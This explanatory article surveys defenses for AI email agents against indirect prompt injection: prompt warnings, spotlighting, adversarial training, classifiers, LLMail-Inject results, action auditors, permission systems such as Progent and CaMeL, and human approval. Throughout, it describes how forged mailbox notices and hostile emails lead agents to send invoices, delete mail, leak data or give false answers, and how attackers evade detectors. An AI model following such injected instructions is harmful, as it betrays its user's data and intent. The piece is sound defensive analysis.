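The simplest defense is a warning in the system prompt that email content is untrusted and must not override the user's request. A variant called the sandwich repeats the user's request after the email, so the model reads it last. Developers can also put markers around each email to show where it begins and ends.

Spotlighting is a stronger form of marking. In one version, software replaces every space in the email with a short random string, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. The attacker can't predict the string, so they can't easily make their text look as if it came from outside the email.

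Wu and colleagues tested these defenses against the forged mailbox state. Without any defense, the attack succeeded in 353 of 480 trials (73.54%). With the general warning, the sandwich, the markers or spotlighting, it succeeded in 342 to 350 trials (71.25% to 72.92%), and chance could explain differences that small. Marking the text probably does little here because it shows only that a notice came by email, and real notices about mailbox faults come by email too.

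A warning written for this attack did better. It told the agent that a claim made in an email about the mailbox is unverified and can't by itself justify sending, deleting or exposing mail. The attack's success rate fell to 60.63%, which is still high given that the warning describes the attack almost exactly.

Small changes to the wording of a warning can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. In tests with hostile web pages, Rahman and Kim told GPT-4o to keep a secret confidential, but their disguised requests still obtained it in 31.9% of trials. A broader rule against disclosing the secret "in any form" reduced this to zero. When they listed specific forbidden behaviors without the general phrase, the rate was 48.8%. A blanket ban suits a secret that the agent never needs to send, but the bookkeeper wants her agent to send invoices to the right people.

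### Training against injections

AI companies also train models on examples of hostile text, rewarding them for ignoring it and finishing the user's task. The training needs a steady supply of new attacks, which companies increasingly generate with other models.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how this works for the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful attacks. The attacking model drafts a hostile message, and a simulator shows it how the agent would reason and act on reading that message. The attacking model can then revise the draft several times before submitting it. The agent read one of the resulting emails while working on an out-of-office reply. It sent the user's resignation to the CEO and never wrote the reply. OpenAI trained a new version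 of the agent on attacks like this one and released it to all Atlas users.

Training can make known attacks much less successful without doing the same for new ones. The SecAlign method trains a model on pairs of responses to prefer the one that ignores the injected instruction. A model trained this way, Meta SecAlign, was hijacked in under 5% of cases on earlier benchmarks, most of which use a few fixed templates. When researchers replayed attacks that people had written for an email competition, 32% succeeded. Rahman and Kim also tested a SecAlign defense, and 32.5% of their disguised requests succeeded.

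### Filters that read the mail first

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories. The kind used here scores each email, and the software flags the email if its score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary mail.

Spam and phishing filters do little against forged mailbox states. Wu and colleagues ran their 120 hostile messages through the four most-downloaded suitable classifiers on Hugging Face, one of which had over 3.3 million downloads. Each classifier flagged between 6 and 11 messages (5% to 9%). The classifiers probably rely on signs such as suspicious links and password requests, which a message written for an agent doesn't need.

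Other filters look specifically for prompt injection. Some are small classifiers trained on examples of it. A larger language model can also judge whether the email contains an attack. A method called TaskTracker compares a language model's internal activity before and after it reads the email, looking for a change that suggests the model has taken on a different task.

### The LLMail-Inject competition

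The largest public test of these filters on email took place between December 2024 and April 2025. In it, 839 participants submitted 461,640 attempts to hijack a simulated email assistant (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025, *LLMail-Inject*). The assistant ran on Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini, both now old models.

Each contestant wrote an email, which the organizers placed in a mailbox of invented messages. A simulated user then asked the assistant for a summary or a fact. The attacker's goal was to make the assistant call its tool for sending mail, with a particular recipient and text. There were four levels:

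| Level | The user's request | What the attacker had to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarize the last two emails | Send a fixed word to a fixed address |
| 2 | Summarize the last ten emails | The same |
| 3 | Answer a question about a project | The same, with an email that the search would find |
| 4 | Answer a question about a budget | Find a profit forecast in another email and send it |

The conditions favored the attackers. They knew which defense they faced and how it worked, though not details such as the spotlighting markers. After every attempt they learned whether the filter had flagged the email and whether the assistant had called the tool, and failed attempts carried no penalty.

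Even so, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded completely. In the main phase, the assistant made the attacker's call with the right content about 24,400 times. The organizers let the assistant run even when a filter had flagged the email, to see which flagged attacks would have worked. Filters had flagged the email in about 21,400 of these cases, or 88%.

Results differed widely by defense. The table shows the share of teams that eventually beat each defense at level 4 with GPT-4o-mini. It also shows each defense's false alarms in a separate test on 1,000 real emails from Enron, an energy company whose emails became public.

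| Defense | Teams that beat it | Ordinary emails wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (Microsoft's Prompt Shield) | 60% | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | None, because it flags nothing |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 4% to 5.7%, depending on the model |
| Language model as judge | 31.8% | 5% |
| All of them together | 16.6% | 10% |

The judge also took the most attempts to beat. Teams that eventually succeeded had first failed an average of 506 times against the judge, 159 times against TaskTracker and 89 times against the text classifier. A few very persistent teams probably raised these averages, since the counts varied widely between teams.

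Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran the judge on every main-phase email that had triggered the tool, and it detected 99.4% of them. Nearly a third of teams had still beaten the judge at level 4. These results are compatible because the detection rate is a share of all those emails, many of them written to get past other defenses, while the teams at level 4 kept trying against the judge itself.

The organizers ran a second phase with a better classifier, a revised judge, new warnings and a list that blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. Because all these parts changed at once, it is unclear which of them helped. It is also unclear whether the combination would be usable, since even the earlier combination flagged a tenth of the Enron mail.

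Spotlighting stopped almost every attack on Phi-3 when the model had many emails to read, but Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't make sense of the altered text. If so, the assistant would also be of little use to its owner.

Replayed without further tuning, attack emails from the competition succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o and 22.8% against the newer GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. Of 500 new attacks that a model wrote in the style of the successful ones, only 10 (2%) worked on GPT-5.2. But forged mailbox states hijacked GPT-5.2 in most trials, so resistance to the competition's style of attack evidently doesn't carry over to every other style.

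### A detector built around the stages of an attack

The competition recorded how far each email got, and a newer detector uses those records. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, September 2026) divides an attack into four stages: the assistant retrieves the email, the email gets past the defenses, the assistant calls the tool, and the call contains the attacker's recipient and content.

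The detector uses a simple model to combine several scores into one. A general text classifier scores the email, and separate classifiers estimate whether it would pass each stage. Fixed rules check for suspicious phrases. Another check compares the email with the user's request, for instance to detect an instruction to send a message when the user didn't ask to send one.

Accuracy would be misleading here because fewer than 1% of the competition's emails succeeded. A detector that always predicted failure would be right more than 99% of the time. The researchers instead report F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of attacks caught.

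At its strict setting, the detector had an average F1 of 0.406 on five test datasets, compared with 0.216 for the best of five existing detectors. It wrongly flagged 7 of 339 harmless texts (2.06%) that contain words typical of attacks. A more sensitive setting raised F1 to 0.643 but flagged more than a quarter of those texts. The texts were designed to be tricky, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary mail could be lower.

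The low false-alarm rate depended on training with such examples. An earlier text classifier, trained without them, flagged 65.2% of the harmless texts. Adding such examples to its training reduced this to 0.6%. The remaining mistakes often involved technical instructions or discussions of security, which also appear in ordinary office mail.

The detector handles unfamiliar attacks poorly. On a separate collection of 1,272 attacks on agents, its strict setting caught only 2.33%. GPT-4.1 mini, an older general-purpose model used as a judge without special training, caught about 75% with a similar number of false alarms. Hashmi and colleagues point out that their detector can run on the owner's computer without sending each email to an outside service, which may matter to someone with confidential mail.

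Attacks also change over time, and the stage classifiers did much worse on later ones. When the researchers mixed the competition's two phases and tested on a random part, the classifiers scored 0.527 at predicting whether an email would trigger the tool. When the researchers trained them on the first phase and tested them on the second, that score fell to 0.077, and the score for predicting complete success fell from 0.167 to zero.

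The detector's high score at one stage is weak evidence that it can recognise a bad recipient. This stage involved predicting, once the assistant had called the tool, whether the recipient would be the attacker's chosen address, and the detector scored 0.939 on the second phase. But all the attackers chose the same address, and about 84% of calls in the first phase went to it. A detector that always answered yes would have scored about 0.91 on that phase.

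An attacker who knows the detector can also adapt to it. When attacks included ordinary words chosen to lower the detector's score, it missed more of them. Adding random harmless text didn't help the attacker.

### Checking the planned action

Once the agent proposes an action, a second model can audit it by comparing it with the user's request, without having to recognize the hostile email. If the bookkeeper asked for a summary and her agent is about to email an invoice to a stranger, the auditor should treat that action as suspicious.

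AlignmentCheck, part of an open-source set of protections called LlamaFirewall, works this way. It reads the agent's visible reasoning and its proposed action, looks for signs of injection or departure from the user's goal, and blocks any action it flags. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, it was the most effective of the defenses that rely on a model's judgment:

| Defense | Successful attacks out of 480 | Rate |
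|---|---|---|
| None | 353 | 73.54% |
| Four general prompt defenses | 342 to 350 | 71.25% to 72.92% |
| Warning about mailbox claims | 291 | 60.63% |
| Three language-model detectors | 334 to 341 | 69.58% to 71.04% |
| AlignmentCheck | 180 | 37.5% |

AlignmentCheck halved the success rate, but three in eight attacks still succeeded. Wu and colleagues explain that sending or deleting mail can look relevant to the user's task if the mailbox seems broken. The agent's reasoning may make this worse, because a deceived agent describes the action as a necessary repair and the auditor reads that description. An auditor that saw only the user's request and the proposed tool call would avoid this problem, but it would have less information for judging legitimate repairs.

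One of the three detectors looked specifically for emails that use a claim about the mailbox to justify a risky action. When it flagged an email, the software added a warning but still gave the email to the agent. The attacks' 69.58% success rate with this detector therefore doesn't show how many it recognized, because the agent may have fallen for many that were flagged. Repeating the test with flagged emails withheld would show how many attacks succeeded because the detector missed them.

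### The case for imperfect defenses

The companies that build these defenses don't claim that the defenses will stop every attack. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It aims to keep making attacks more difficult and expensive. Writing for Google, Gavish (2026) similarly says in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem one solves before moving on.

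Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that some of the tools Google's Gemini model uses on people's behalf need access to untrusted data, which exposes it to these attacks. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, generates variations on them, and uses these to retrain Gemini and its filters. It combines the filters with rules that software enforces. Gavish says that training has reduced attack success without making Gemini less efficient at routine work, but gives no figures. Better evidence for training is that newer models resist standard attacks far more often than older ones did.

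The email competition supports the argument that such defenses make attacks harder. Contestants needed hundreds of attempts to beat the judge even with full feedback, and the stranger writing to the bookkeeper would get almost no feedback. The attacker may also face a trade-off between avoiding detection and hijacking the agent. In the competition's main phase, about 19% of flagged emails triggered the tool, compared with 4% of unflagged ones. Part of that gap exists because some contestants sent harmless emails to see how the filters would react.

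The extra effort an attack takes protects people less if the stranger can do that work in private. With a copy of the bookkeeper's agent, the stranger can test many messages and send her only the one that works. They can then send it to thousands of other people who use the same product, so the effort per victim becomes small. But once the provider discovers the message, it can update the filter for all its customers. The outcome then depends largely on how quickly the provider finds out, and companies use automated attackers to try to find such messages first.

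### A false claim in ordinary words

A more basic objection is that some attacks depend on a claim that can't be checked from the text. Suppose the bookkeeper receives a notice that her mailbox is 98% full and that she should delete old messages. Her mail provider might have sent it because it is true, or the stranger might have copied a real notice word for word. A filter that reads only the text must treat the two messages alike, so it will either block a useful notice or miss the attack. Training can't fix this, because the text doesn't contain the fact that distinguishes them.

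Wu and colleagues say this is why text-based defenses did so little against their attack. Their own guard avoids the problem by checking the claim with the mail service.

The objection is strongest when the rest of the message is as ordinary as the claim. A real notice about a full mailbox might well include a suggestion to delete old mail, but not a request to send billing records to an outside address. A filter can flag that request even if it can't check whether the mailbox is full. The sender's address, if available to the filter, is another clue that doesn't depend on the claim.

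Rahman and Kim provide evidence that a separate detector can notice such requests even when the agent doesn't. When a model was asked only whether a web page contained an injection, it flagged every version of their disguised pages and raised no false alarms. Asking the question directly seems to help a good deal. But these pages all tried to leak a secret, and the attacker had worded them to persuade the agent, not to evade the detector. The result is some evidence that a detector could catch the theft of an invoice, but much weaker evidence that it could catch a false notice that leads the agent to delete mail.

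### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

An email filter has to classify ordinary messages correctly almost all the time, because nearly all messages are ordinary. Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The bookkeeper receives 100 messages a day, one message in 1,000 is hostile, and the filter catches 90% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. Over 100 days, she receives 10,000 messages:

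| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Ordinary | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

She gets about one false alarm a day. Of the roughly 109 messages that the filter flags, only 9 are hostile, so about 92% of alerts are wrong. That share is higher if hostile messages are rarer. At the 5% false-alarm rate that the competition's judge had on Enron mail, she would get about five false alarms a day, and with all the defenses together she would get about ten.

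If the software hides flagged messages from the agent, the agent's summary leaves out an ordinary email every day, which might be a client's question about a payment. If it asks the user about each one, she has to read them herself, and after weeks of false alarms she may approve the next message without looking. The software can avoid both problems by letting flagged messages through with a warning to the agent. But when Wu and colleagues did this with their mailbox-claim detector, 334 of 480 attacks still succeeded.

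## Can permissions be arranged so that a hijacked agent can do little harm?

Even if the stranger's message gets past every filter and misleads the bookkeeper's agent, the ordinary software that handles every tool call can still block the sending of the invoice. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose as a design rule that once a model has read untrusted text, the system around it must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They think developers can achieve this for agents built for particular jobs, but probably not for general-purpose agents that rely on current language models.

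An email agent's job is limited, but it includes sending private information to people. The defenses below therefore differ mainly in how much of the agent's ordinary work they allow.

### Fewer tools and fewer recipients

The oldest rule for limiting the harm is *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. Gmail's permission scopes are too coarse to enforce this, but a developer can add finer limits in the software between the model and the mail service.

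For the morning summary, that software can give the model only two tools, search and read. A deceived model may still write a call to send the invoice, but the software has no sending tool to carry it out. If the bookkeeper later asks for a reply to a client, the software starts a new run with the sending tool added. The context of that run normally doesn't include the stranger's message.

A read-only run protects her better if it uses a read-only token, because the mail service then rejects any attempt to send, even if the developer's software has a bug. The software must also block other ways of sending data out, such as web requests and loading images from outside servers.

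When the agent does need to send mail, the software can restrict the recipients. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes a capability gate, which determines which tools an agent has, from per-call authorization, which determines whether the agent may make a particular call with the values it contains. Developers often confuse the two. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and found that all three have a capability gate by default and none has per-call authorization. With only a capability gate, an agent that may send mail can send it to any well-formed address.

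Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, adds the missing check by comparing each call with a list the operator wrote in advance and blocking any tool or value that isn't on it. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain carried out a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account. ScopeGate blocked the same call because the account wasn't on the list.

ScopeGate also refused all 48 calls in a prepared set of attempts to get around it. In another test, a language model played the attacker and was told the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorized attempts in 40 rounds, and none succeeded. The test was small, but a fixed check, unlike a model, always gives the same result for the same call. The larger risk is a mistake in the code. An early version of ScopeGate accepted a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", because this value passed a simple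 comparison with the spending limit. Mellafe Zuvic found and fixed the mistake.

The model must not control the list of approved addresses. If the bookkeeper's agent could approve any address it found in her mail, the stranger could email her an address and get the agent to approve it. But if she has to approve each address herself, the agent can't answer a new client until she has done so.

A hijacked agent can still deceive the people on the list, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against exempting mail within an organization from review.

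### Rules written for each task

Fixed permissions are the same for every task, even though an agent needs to send mail when it replies to a message but not when it summarizes one. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes new rules for each task. Before the agent reads any mail, a language model reads the user's request and lists the tool calls the task requires, with limits on their arguments. Ordinary code then blocks every call that the rules don't allow.

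Some tasks need more permissions once they are under way. In the example that Shi and colleagues use, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

1. The first rules allow only a search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes wider rules that allow the agent to read recent mail and post on Slack.
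3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes narrower rules that allow posts only to that name.
4. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this deceives the model, it proposes wider rules again, this time to allow sending mail.

Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the rules P allow. New rules P′ are a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent automatically applies changes that narrow the agent's permissions. It treats any other change as an expansion, which needs approval. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, compares the new permissions with the old ones, so a deceived model can't disguise an expansion as a narrowing. The model can still request an expansion, and the request in step 4 reaches the approver in the same way as the legitimate request in step 2.

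On AgentDojo, Progent's first rules alone reduced the attack success rate against a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 2.5%. With rule updates, the rate fell to 1.0%, even though Progent automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to consider.

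Progent did much worse against forged mailbox states. Wu and colleagues found that 128 of 480 attacks (26.67%) still succeeded, compared with 353 without a defense. They explain that a call can be within the agent's permissions and look relevant to the task even though a false claim prompted it. For example, if the bookkeeper asks her agent to tidy her mailbox, the rules have to allow deletion, and a forged notice can then influence which messages the agent deletes.

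False answers may explain even more of the 128. Progent restricts tool calls, and Shi and colleagues say that it doesn't handle attacks on the agent's text output. Wu and colleagues report the Progent results by model and not by the attacker's goal, but a comparison with their undefended trials is suggestive:

| Model | False answers that succeeded without a defense, out of 20 | All attacks that succeeded against Progent, out of 80 |
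|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5 | 17 | 23 |
| GLM-4.6 | 17 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 24 |
| Total | 95 | 128 |

The second column closely follows the first. If Progent stopped none of the false answers, only 33 of the attacks that still succeeded involved stealing, sending, cluttering or deleting mail, compared with 258 without a defense. The figure of 33 is a guess from the totals. Wu and colleagues treat showing text to the user as one of the agent's operations, so their version of Progent may have blocked some false answers.

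### Planning before reading

Another approach is to choose the actions before any hostile text can influence the choice. In the simplest version, called plan-then-execute, the model reads the user's request and commits to a list of tool calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add a step or change the address, which is already in the plan, but it can still change what the email says.

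Willison's dual LLM pattern separates the work further. A planning model can use the tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers and gives the planning model only their names, so the planning model can refer to an answer without reading it.

For some tasks, the software can also restrict what the quarantined model may answer. Suppose the bookkeeper wants this month's invoices sent to her accountant. The software can show each document to a separate copy of the model and ask whether it is an invoice, allowing only yes or no as an answer. A hostile document can still be included by mistake, but it can't affect how the software treats the others.

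A reply to a client needs free text, so a yes or no isn't enough. In the email assistant that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analyze, the quarantined model that drafts a reply can still follow hostile instructions in the email it is answering. It could put private details from its context into the draft, or write instructions meant for the next reader's agent. The planning model would send the draft without seeing its text.

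### Sending Bob a document

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced CaMeL in 2025. It addresses part of this problem by tracking where each value came from. The planning model writes a short program, and ordinary software called an *interpreter* runs it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that the interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those labels against a policy.

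Willison explains the need for this with a request to send Bob a document he asked for at a meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. Suppose the bookkeeper makes this request, and an attacker has altered the notes:

1. The planning model reads her request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a program that opens the notes, gets Bob's address and the document's name from them, fetches the document and sends it.
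2. The interpreter opens the notes and marks them as untrusted. The planning model doesn't see them.
3. The quarantined model extracts the address and the document's name. Because of the altered notes, it returns the attacker's address instead of Bob's.
4. The interpreter fetches the document and records who may read it.
5. Just before sending, the interpreter compares the recipient with the document's permitted readers. The attacker isn't among them, so the interpreter stops the call.

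At that point, the values have these labels:

| Value | Where it came from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The covering sentence | The plan | Trusted |
| The meeting notes | A file that other people can edit | Untrusted |
| The recipient's address | The quarantined model, from the notes | Untrusted |
| The document's name | The quarantined model, from the notes | Untrusted |
| The document | The file store, found by an untrusted name | Untrusted, and private to its listed readers |

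The two separate models alone would not have stopped the last step. The plan already included sending a document to whatever address was in the notes, so the attacker didn't need to add an action.

The policy in step 5 works only if the document has an accurate list of readers. If Bob has never had access to the document, the interpreter stops the message to him too, and the bookkeeper has to approve it. A simpler policy would refuse any recipient whose address came from untrusted text. This would stop the attacker without a list of readers, but it would also stop the legitimate request, because Bob's real address comes from the same notes. The bookkeeper could avoid this by giving the address herself or keeping it in a contact list that the software trusts.

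Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, can find such a conflict before any tool runs. It maps every path the program could take and checks whether any of them breaks a rule, such as one forbidding direct messages to untrusted recipients. If the program fails, CaMeLoT shows the planning model the offending path so that the model can write another program. Checking early saves work, but it can't detect whether someone has altered the notes, because no tool has opened them yet.

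### The cost in completed tasks

A planning model that can't see what its tools return has to anticipate everything, including the format of each result, so it fails more often at legitimate work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on 112 professional tasks in which one agent coordinates four others. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that it shrinks as models get better at planning.

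These tests ran CaMeL without any policies on where data may go. They therefore measure how much planning before reading reduces performance, not the effect of a check like the one that protected the bookkeeper's document. Strict policies would probably block some legitimate tasks as well.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL can fail when one agent passes work to another. They had three agents, each protected by CaMeL, summarize job applications from a database and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. Hostile text in the database reached the summary, which the coordinating agent then put into its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole instruction as trusted and planned an extra email to an outside address.

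The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, gives the receiving agent two separate inputs: an instruction that its planning model can read, and values that the model can't. The interpreter refuses any instruction that contains data from a tool. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL across 949 test cases for each of five models. Multi-CaMeL completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks on average than CaMeL on each agent, or 0.85 points fewer for the two strongest models. But GPT-5.5 resisted all of these attacks without CaMeL, so the benchmark is no longer a hard test for the best models.

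Some tasks don't fit this design however good the model is. For example, an agent can't plan the steps for "do what Alice's email asks" without reading the email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that an email assistant's choice of actions should very rarely depend on untrusted text. That seems right for summaries, searches and most replies, but less so when the owner wants the agent to work through a to-do list sent by a colleague. Progent allows such a task if someone approves the wider rules.

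A plan can also contain choices, and hostile text can influence what the agent chooses. Suppose the bookkeeper tells her agent to archive a client's invoice if the client has paid and to send a reminder otherwise. A false email about a payment can lead the agent to archive an unpaid invoice, which the plan allows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this "branch steering" and finds that it remains possible for agents that operate a computer screen, even though attackers can't add new actions to the plan.

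### Checking a claim with the mail server

The forged mailbox state depends on a claim that software can check. EmailStateGuard, the prototype by Wu and colleagues, checks such claims before the agent acts. If a message says that the mailbox is full, the guard looks up the owner's storage use on the mail server. It can also check whether the mailbox is available, how many messages it holds, and whether the server has recorded any failed deliveries. If the server's records contradict the claim or can't confirm it, the guard blocks the operation.

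Even when a reported fault is real, the guard still checks that the tool, the recipient and the extent of the operation suit both the fault and the user's task. For example, a full mailbox doesn't justify sending its contents to an outside address as a backup.

None of the 480 attacks succeeded against this guard. If each attack had an independent chance *p* of success, the largest value of *p* that would still produce no successes in at least 5% of such experiments satisfies

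(1 − *p*)⁴⁸⁰ = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 0.6%. Wu and colleagues use a slightly different method and report an upper limit of 0.79%. Both figures treat the trials as independent. If only the 120 different messages count, the limit is about 2.5%.

Those limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. All 480 relied on the kind of claim the guard was built to check, and Wu and colleagues describe no trials in which the attacker knew about the guard and adapted to it. If an attacker posing as a colleague asked for a customer list, the request would contain no claim about the mailbox, so the first check would have nothing to examine. The second check would have to stop the request alone, and the trials don't show how well it works without the first.

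Wu and colleagues' defense results also don't include how often the guard blocks legitimate work. The guard can read the storage limit only from servers that support a particular IMAP extension, so on other servers it might refuse a cleanup that the owner needs. Even so, checking with the server seems clearly worth adding for the claims it covers, since the agent already has access to the account and no longer has to guess from the text of an email.

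### Asking the owner

When software can't decide whether a call is legitimate, it can ask the owner. This works only if the approval screen gives her enough information to notice a problem. "Allow your assistant to send an email?" describes the invoice theft and an ordinary reply equally well. For the message to Bob, she would need to see:

- the full address, and not just the name "Bob"
- the complete message and its attachments, as the mail service will send them
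- where the address and the choice of document came from
- the request of hers that the message is meant to fulfill

The third item is the hardest to provide. An ordinary agent's explanation of why it chose an address may repeat the attacker's story. CaMeL's interpreter keeps a record that doesn't depend on the model's explanation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that such records could make human review more efficient. The screen could then show the bookkeeper that the address came from meeting notes that other people can edit.

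Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent can hide stolen data in characters that don't appear on a screen, so even a user who reads the message carefully may approve the theft. Software should remove such characters or make them visible before asking the user for approval. Reviewing a message is also much harder through a voice assistant than on a desktop computer.

People stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless, because each careful check takes time and almost never finds anything. If the agent asks the bookkeeper for approval 20 times a day, she sees about 5,000 requests in a working year, and perhaps one is hostile. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite research on mental fatigue, on privacy notices that users found annoying and stopped reading, and on people without expertise who rely too much on a computer's advice. An agent that is usually right gives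 its owner good reason to trust it, and that trust helps the attacker when the agent is wrong.

Asking the owner less often is therefore part of the defense. The software can run a search without asking, refuse to transfer the whole mailbox, and ask only when it lacks information the owner has, such as whether Bob has changed his address. Progent's figures are encouraging, since only 6% of rule changes needed a decision. But its perfect result with human review came from a benchmark, not from busy people who had used the system for months.

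Even an attentive owner can't stop an attack that never produces an approval request, such as one that makes the agent give her a false answer. She may also approve a harmful action that looks correct, such as a reply to a known client with the wrong account number.

### Recording whose task it is

An approval also has to reach the software that acts on it. If the bookkeeper agrees to send Bob one document, her agent should receive permission to send that message and nothing else. With most current tokens, the mail service can check only that the agent may send mail, not whether the bookkeeper approved the message.

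*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that software should decide at each tool call whose authority the agent is using and for what task. It separates the record of who gave authority to whom from the record of where the information behind the action came from. A mailbox belongs in both, because the agent needs permission to open it and strangers write its contents. In the invoice theft, the first record would show that the bookkeeper had let the agent send mail, but only the second would show that a stranger had prompted this message.

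Siu and colleagues divide the decision into four questions, here applied to the invoice:

1. Is the agent still pursuing a goal that the bookkeeper authorized?
2. Does sending the invoice help with that goal?
3. Did the instruction come from someone entitled to give it?
4. May this recipient see this information?

Software can answer the fourth question by checking a list of permitted readers. To answer the first two, it must interpret what she wanted, and to answer the third, it must identify which text caused the model's choice. Siu and colleagues treat the methods for answering such questions as ideals that real systems can only approximate.

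Existing standards provide some of the parts needed to limit what an agent can do. OAuth gives the agent a token that expires and that the owner can revoke. An extension, Token Exchange, lets a program trade its token for one that records whom the next program is acting for. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, builds on OAuth. Its July 2026 rules require each token to name the server it is for, so that another server can't use it.

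Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, compared these standards with what an agent needs when it passes work to other agents. This is part of their assessment, which rests on their own reading of the specifications:

| Need | OAuth 2.1 | Token Exchange | MCP rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace each action to the person who authorized it | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Give each further agent fewer permissions | Partly | Partly | No |
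| Make a stolen token useless to the thief | No | No | Partly |
| Use tokens that expire quickly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Other standards fill some of the gaps. Two of them tie a token to a key that only the token's rightful holder has, and some tokens let any holder remove permissions but not add them. Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard that combines all these protections for agents that delegate to one another. They also found that three agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, do not limit delegated authority by default. Mellafe Zuvic had independently reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph.

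Suppose the bookkeeper's email agent asks a separate calendar agent to find a time for a meeting with Tom. In common practice, the email agent may pass on its own token, so anyone who hijacks the calendar agent can also read her mail. Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a program that issues a new token at each handover. The calendar agent would receive a token that expires soon, works only for that agent and covers only her calendar. The broker then checks every call without using a model.

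In 2,000 simulated cases, a hijacked agent with an ordinary token could carry out all 8,100 possible actions, while one using the broker could carry out an average of 1.5. The size of that gap means little, because the researchers chose how many actions the simulation contained and how small each task was. The useful result is that, with the broker, the number of actions a hijacked agent can take no longer grows with the size of the system. Each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second, so speed is no reason to leave out such a check. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a related product.

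A token can carry these limits only if someone has stated them. A broker can easily turn "Send Bob the contract" into permission to send one document to one recipient. If the owner instead says "Deal with my mail while I'm away", the limits are unclear, and a broker that grants permission to read, send and delete mail for two weeks has restricted almost nothing. Recording the purpose lets an investigator later compare each action with what the owner asked for, but to prevent harm, the software has to turn that purpose into limits on particular calls.

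### When the recipient and the operation are both legitimate

Suppose a client emails a bookkeeper about a payment, and she tells her agent to reply with whatever information the client needs. The agent is allowed to search her mail and write to this client. If the client's email contains malicious instructions, they can lead the agent to include another client's prices in the reply. A narrow scope, a list of approved recipients and a fixed plan would all allow this reply.

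Labels on the data can stop a hijacked agent from sending prices to the wrong person, if the software has a record of who may see them. An ordinary mailbox has few such labels. A reasonable first guess is that only the people who received an email may read it, but this is too strict for a bookkeeper, who often has to pass figures from one person to another. The software could ask her to approve any reply that draws on mail its recipient has never seen. That would interrupt her less often than asking about every message, and she would be able to judge each request.

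Labels that restrict who may read information don't protect people from false information. If the agent summarizes a stranger's email for Tom, the summary has to include some of what the stranger wrote, which may be a false account number. Software can show Tom which parts came from outside, but it can't remove them all without making the summary useless. Tom should confirm a changed account number by phone, as he would if the bookkeeper had forwarded the email herself.

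An attacker can also influence a choice among permitted options. Shi and colleagues say Progent can't prevent such attacks, and give the example of a seller who tricks an agent into favoring the seller's product. If the bookkeeper asks her agent to pick the best of three quotes for new software, a hostile quote can trick the agent into choosing it without making any forbidden call. She can reduce this risk by having the agent list the prices and terms, then choosing herself.

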